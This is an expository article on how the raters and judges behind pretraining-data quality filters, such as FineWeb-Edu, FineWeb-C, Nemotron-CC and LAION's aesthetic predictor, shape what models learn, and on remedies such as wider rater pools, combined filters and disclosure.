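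Comparisons of existing models suggest that pretraining influences the political opinions models express. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in models' training data and the stances the models expressed on eight policy issues. If each issue counts as one data point, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which examines opinions on US Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between models' opinions and those in their post-training data. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer changed the filter, and the major filtered datasets already have similar political content.

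### The missing experiment

None of these studies replaces only the raters whose judgments trained a filter and then retrains the model. *QuRating* varies the question it puts to the same judge. Liu and colleagues vary whose opinions a model learns, but they put those opinions directly into its training answers. Mannering and colleagues surveyed 47 people and found that attractive faces influenced rankings less when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference, but they did not train a generator on the two sets of rankings.

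The missing experiment would need two groups of people to rate the same items on the same question. Researchers would fit the same kind of filter to each group's ratings, use each filter to keep the same share of the same data pool, and train identical models on the data each filter keeps. They would repeat the process with ratings from other members of one of the groups, to measure how much the models differ just because different individuals took part. People from outside both groups should judge the models before and after post-training.

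An audit of the data can't replace this, partly because it usually covers only one filter. Taylor and colleagues could show which images LAION's predictor kept and dropped, but not which ones a predictor trained on other people's ratings would have kept. Some of the pattern may come from CLIP, in which case using new raters would change the selection less than the audit suggests.

The size of a change in the data is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents making up about 1% of the tokens cut bad choices from 45% to 9%. An audit of topics could easily miss a change that small. The FineWeb-Edu filter, by contrast, drastically changed the mix of subjects but raised average test scores in *Organize the Web* by less than three points. Later training can strengthen, weaken or reverse the effect of earlier data.

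Cost is a serious obstacle at the scale of *Alignment Pretraining*, where each model took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. But a *QuRating* model took the equivalent of about 200 hours. Training three models of that size for each of the three filters would take about 1,800 hours, less than a tenth of the time for one *Alignment Pretraining* model. Collecting enough ratings from two different groups might well cost more than the training.

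## Ways to change whose judgment counts

Developers who want to reduce a small group's influence can change who rates the examples, how they combine the ratings, how many filters they use, or how much they rely on any filter. They have to choose without knowing how much each change would affect the finished model.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
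| Wider rater pool | Who judges the examples | Finding raters in every language and outside the usual circles | Volunteer ratings in over 100 languages |
| Scores that keep disagreement | How ratings combine | Many ratings per item, plus details about each rater | Predicting people's ratings, but not choosing training data |
| Several filters together | How many ideas of quality can admit an item | Scoring everything several times | Models with 8 billion parameters |
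| Selection by test results | Tests have the final say | Many extra training runs | Common among developers of text filters |
| Removing only noise | How much the filter decides | More mediocre text in the corpus | Small models |
| Disclosure | Who can check the filter | An audit before training | Open projects, in part |

### Recruiting other raters

In FineWeb-C, volunteers rate how educational web pages are in languages they can read. Hugging Face announced the project in *FineWeb2-C* (2024), warning that a language model's ratings work well for English but may not for other languages. After about two weeks, 321 people had given 34,571 ratings. By the following July, the total had reached 58,185 ratings from 465 people, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb-C* (2025), so more than half had come in the first two weeks. The project's data page, Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*, lists only one more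 person and three more ratings, and the company is no longer actively working on the project.

The ratings cover 122 languages, but unevenly. The data page lists 90 with at least ten rated pages, counting each script separately, and only 28 reached the original goal of 1,000 pages. Bavarian has 1,000 rated pages, while Bangla, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, has 15.

In 26 of the 90 languages, one person rated every page. Even among the 28 languages with 1,000 pages, one person gave more than 90% of the ratings in at least 15, including Japanese, Persian and Mandarin. A filter trained on the Bavarian ratings would imitate the judgments of a single volunteer, who also rated most of the pages in four other Germanic languages and gave 8% of the project's ratings.

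Pages average about 1.3 ratings each, too few to measure agreement between raters in most of these languages. Hugging Face publishes every rating with a code for the rater, but leaves users to calculate agreement themselves. Vietnamese and Danish offer the best chance of measuring it, with 2,869 and 2,573 ratings for 1,000 pages each.

Hugging Face announced *scandi-fine-web-cleaner* as the first model trained on these labels. The filter, which its documentation calls a demo, detects garbled text and wrong-language pages in Danish and Swedish data. In testing, 95% of the pages it flagged were real problems, and it caught 70% of the problem pages. Those percentages match a test with only 57 problem pages, of which it caught 40. The filter doesn't use the educational ratings, so it can't show whether a wider pool of raters would choose different training data.

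FineWeb-C widened the range of raters' languages more than the range of their backgrounds. Volunteers needed a Hugging Face account, so most were presumably already interested in AI, and they applied a criterion that Hugging Face had chosen. For images, Caldas Vianna proposes collecting ratings from people in the Global South, people from marginalised cultures, and people who don't use image generators or even computers. Such people are unlikely to find a rating site themselves, so somebody would have to recruit them. Hiring professional raters isn't enough to diversify the pool. Caldas Vianna notes that a team at Tsinghua University hired a rating company whose raters mostly had university degrees, and in the study by Chen and colleagues, people's ratings differed most by education.

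A cheaper option is to use human ratings only to choose a language-model judge, as Ali and colleagues did with their panel. Negoiță and colleagues compared judges for Romanian on 100 texts. They rated 50 Romanian pages by hand, but the other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept the English classifier's scores, so half of the test measured agreement with the English filter.

Turki and colleagues hypothesize that quality is a measurable density of information and coherence "rather than subjective preference", which would make local raters less necessary. They trained billion-parameter models on pages chosen by different classifiers. A classifier trained on many languages gave slightly better average test scores than one trained only on the target language (42.4% against 41.9% for Chinese, and 38.6% against 37.5% for Spanish). For French, even a classifier trained only on Nordic languages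 did better than the French one. But these results show which pages help a model do well on tests, and French or Chinese readers might choose different ones. The classifiers' examples of quality also included questions from two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and INCLUDE, and versions of both were among the tests.

### Keeping disagreement

Recruiting varied raters achieves less if the developer averages their ratings. In the earlier toy example, Ana gave an abstract painting a 9 and Ben gave it a 1. A prediction of 5 matches their average but is 4 points off for each of them.

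Chen and colleagues proved the general rule. If *P* is a prediction, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>n</sub> are people's ratings and *r̄* is their average, then

|*P* − *r̄*| ≤ (1/*n*) Σ |*P* − *r*<sub>j</sub>|

The error in predicting a group's average rating can't exceed the average error in predicting its members' ratings. A model can therefore predict average ratings well, the usual target in this field, without predicting any one person's taste well.

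Chen and colleagues' own model uses the image and facts about the rater, such as age, gender and education. They trained it on ratings of photographs and artworks, with about 25 raters for each picture. It can predict one person's rating from that person's traits, or the spread of a group's ratings from the mix of traits in the group. Training it on random groups of different sizes, from two people upwards, improved its predictions for new people by 20.9% and left its predictions of group averages about as good as before.

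Goree and colleagues are more doubtful about personal scores, because they found that the scores also suited some people much better than others. They connect this to an argument from feminist aesthetics that supposedly objective standards for subjective pleasures tend to be biased. They advise against using benchmark datasets to evaluate personalised models, and urge caution about using machine learning to account for differences in taste at all.

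Data filters add a further difficulty because one corpus has to serve everybody. With separate predictions for Ana and Ben, a developer could require an average of at least 6, which would exclude the painting, or keep anything that either of them would give an 8 or more, which would include it. The developer could also fill half the corpus with each person's favourites. Somebody still has to choose the rule. Neither Chen's team nor Goree's trained an image generator on pictures selected this way. A developer would also need new ratings, because most of the Simulacra and logo data has only one rating per picture, which can't show whether people disagree about it.

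### Combining several filters

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combined three text classifiers so that a page needs a high score from only one of them. Two were trained to predict the educational scores that two different language models gave to the same 460,000 pages Hugging Face had used, and the third is the DCLM classifier. Each classifier sorts all pages into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 (lowest) to 19 (highest). A page's final score is the highest of its three numbers, so a page that only one classifier places in the top 5% still gets a 19.

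The researchers had reason to expect a large gain from combining classifiers. In one crawl, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers together picked 11.4 million pages as high quality but agreed on only 10.1% of them. To test the combination, the researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The last column of this table is calculated from their published scores.

| Classifier | Text rated high quality | Average on nine tests | Average without Social IQa |
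|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| Educational, Mixtral's labels | 9% | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Educational, Nemotron's labels | 14% | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Last three combined | 25% | 59.4 | 61.1 |

The combination ranks first only because of one test, Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations. Two of the models scored about 34% on it, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, while the others scored about 46%. Without that test, DCLM is slightly ahead. The combination's clear benefit is that it roughly doubled or tripled the amount of usable text with little or no loss in performance.

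A union of filters helps only where the filters differ. Suppose filters A and B imitate the same school rubric with different judges, and filter C imitates forum answers.

| Page | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on photosynthesis | keep | keep | keep |
| Article on ancient Rome | keep | keep | drop |
| Forum advice on car repairs | drop | drop | keep |
| Short story | drop | drop | keep |
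| Match report | drop | drop | drop |

Filters A and B together keep two pages, the same two that A keeps alone. A and C together keep four. All three filters reject the match report, so no combination of them keeps it.

NVIDIA's two educational classifiers resemble A and B. NVIDIA trained both on the same pages and, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, they use the same text embedding as FineWeb-Edu's classifier. All three also favour Wikipedia style. Taking the highest score also lets in pages that any one classifier overrates. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious authors could restyle their pages to get past a filter, and under NVIDIA's rule they would need a high score from only one of the three.

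### Selecting by test results

Besides using the combined scores, Su and colleagues tested each of the 20 groups by continuing the training of a partly trained model on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group. They averaged the model's results on nine tests and used these averages to merge the 20 groups into five quality levels. The 20 training runs used a trillion tokens in all, as many as one full run in the comparison of classifiers.

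The tests set the boundaries between levels but didn't change the classifiers' order. Groups 0 to 6 became the lowest level and group 19 the highest. Because the classifiers had already sorted the pages, the tests could evaluate only whole groups, so a good play in group 3 would get the same label as everything else in that group.

As with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, selecting by results gives more influence to whoever writes and chooses the tests. Weights & Biases' *Quality Classifier Comparison*, an online log of experiments, shows how the choice of test can change which examples of quality work best. The experimenters trained classifiers on different examples, used each classifier to pick the top 20% of a FineWeb sample, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the selected text. Academic papers and Wikipedia worked especially well as examples on their internal evaluation. But Stack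 Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, worked best when they measured how well the models predicted text, with Wikipedia close behind.

People who want a kind of writing to count could therefore contribute tests instead of ratings. If a developer's tests included finishing a scene from a play, selection by results might start to favour pages with dialogue. The dispute would then be about how much weight to give each test.

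### Removing only noise

Developers could instead use filters only for text that hardly anyone would defend. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o mini label 20,000 FineWeb documents line by line, then trained a classifier to find low-quality lines. They preferred letting some bad lines through to discarding good ones. Small models trained on the cleaned text scored higher than those trained on the original. Still, GPT-4o mini wrote its own descriptions of what was wrong with each line, so its judgment determined which lines counted as low-quality.

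Hand-written rules against noise remove some text that other filters score highly. Su and colleagues found that a standard set of rules discarded 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored at 3 or higher. When they exempted such text from the rules, the model's MMLU score rose from 54.1% to 57.5%, while its average on the other tests barely changed.

A simpler option is to lower the filter's cut-off score. Hugging Face offers a version of FineWeb-Edu with a minimum score of 2, which is about four times the size of the usual one. In Su and colleagues' comparison, models trained on the two versions both averaged 53.2% over ten tests. The looser version did better on HellaSwag (75.4% against 70.7%) and the stricter one on CommonsenseQA (30.0% against 25.5%). The stricter version contains many near-duplicates and only about 0.2 trillion distinct tokens, so repetition may have lowered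 its scores. Still, a developer planning a training run of this length could have included pages that scored 2 without lowering the average score.

NVIDIA also had a language model rewrite low-scoring pages in Wikipedia style. Training on the rewritten pages instead of the originals raised the average test score by 1.5 points. Rewriting may preserve the information on a page, though Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten pages were faithful to the originals. It also removes the writer's style, so it doesn't address the objection that filters favour one way of writing.

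### Publishing the choices

Outsiders could trace the preferences behind LAION's predictor and FineWeb-Edu because their makers had published ratings, prompts or labels. To make such checks possible before a model trains on the selected data, developers would need to publish:

- how many people rated the examples, how they were recruited and how many ratings each gave;
- the reference corpus or rubric, and the name of any language-model judge;
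- the threshold and the share of items that reached it;
- the share kept for each subject, language, region and group of people.

Developers already have most of this information, so publishing it would take little work. They would need an audit to measure the share of each group's pages that the filter keeps, but the audit need not be large. A random sample of 10,000 pages from a group is enough to measure a pass rate of 10% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Identifying which group a page belongs to is harder, and a detector as unreliable as the one for African American Language could make the published figures misleading. Subjects and languages are easier to identify.

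In their datasheet for FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues describe the dataset's purpose, funding and language, and link openness to their release of the full processing code. They also warn that the dataset may reproduce harmful biases found on the web. Adding exclusion rates would also show the biases that filtering itself introduces.

Developers can also publish scores and leave the filtering to others. *SWEb* (2024) notes that RedPajama-v2 does this by supplying many quality signals without setting thresholds. Common Crawl now labels the pages it crawls by subject category and by whether they meet the standard of GneissWeb, an IBM dataset, so users can apply that standard or ignore it.

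Some projects have also replaced one overall score with several narrower ones. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) labels science and technology, educational value and toxic content separately because language models labelled "text quality" inconsistently. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) uses separate scores for coherence, information value and educational quality in German. The models in *propella-1* (2026) label documents in 57 languages for 18 properties, and their developers have released more than three billion sets of labels.

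Separate labels for qualities such as coherence and educational value let a developer keep a coherent story that teaches nothing, which a filter using a single educational score would probably remove. But separate labels don't necessarily widen the rater pool. Propella-1's developers checked its labels against those of a commercial language model, so high agreement mainly shows that the two models label text similarly.

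### Plural measures and consent

Taylor and colleagues want similar changes for images. They oppose building a "better" universal aesthetic score and recommend measures that describe a picture without ranking it. A developer could then state, for example, that a generator favours photorealism or a particular visual culture. Murray and colleagues had already labelled 14 photographic styles in AVA, including motion blur and long exposure. Taylor and colleagues suggest that such descriptions could help artists find a suitable model, but doubt that companies will publish them voluntarily. A company that wants to call its generator the best has little reason to admit that others are better for some purposes.

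They also warn that including more people in the training data can harm them. Some independent artists and photographers have lost work to image generators, and a fairer filter might bring in more work by neglected artists, who could then face competition from generators trained on it. People have also used generators to make sexual images of women without their consent, and a filter that lets in more pictures of women could make this worse.

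Including more people's judgments conflicts with respecting consent only for some remedies. Describing a generator's output more fully needs no extra training pictures, and recruiting more varied raters needs only the raters' consent. Changing which pictures are selected, however, can add pictures whose makers or subjects have not agreed to their use. Developers could first limit the pool to material they have permission to use, then apply several standards of quality to it.

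Requiring consent for both pictures and ratings might narrow the pool of raters. Of the three collections that trained LAION's predictor, only Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the one made by AI enthusiasts, had consent for both.
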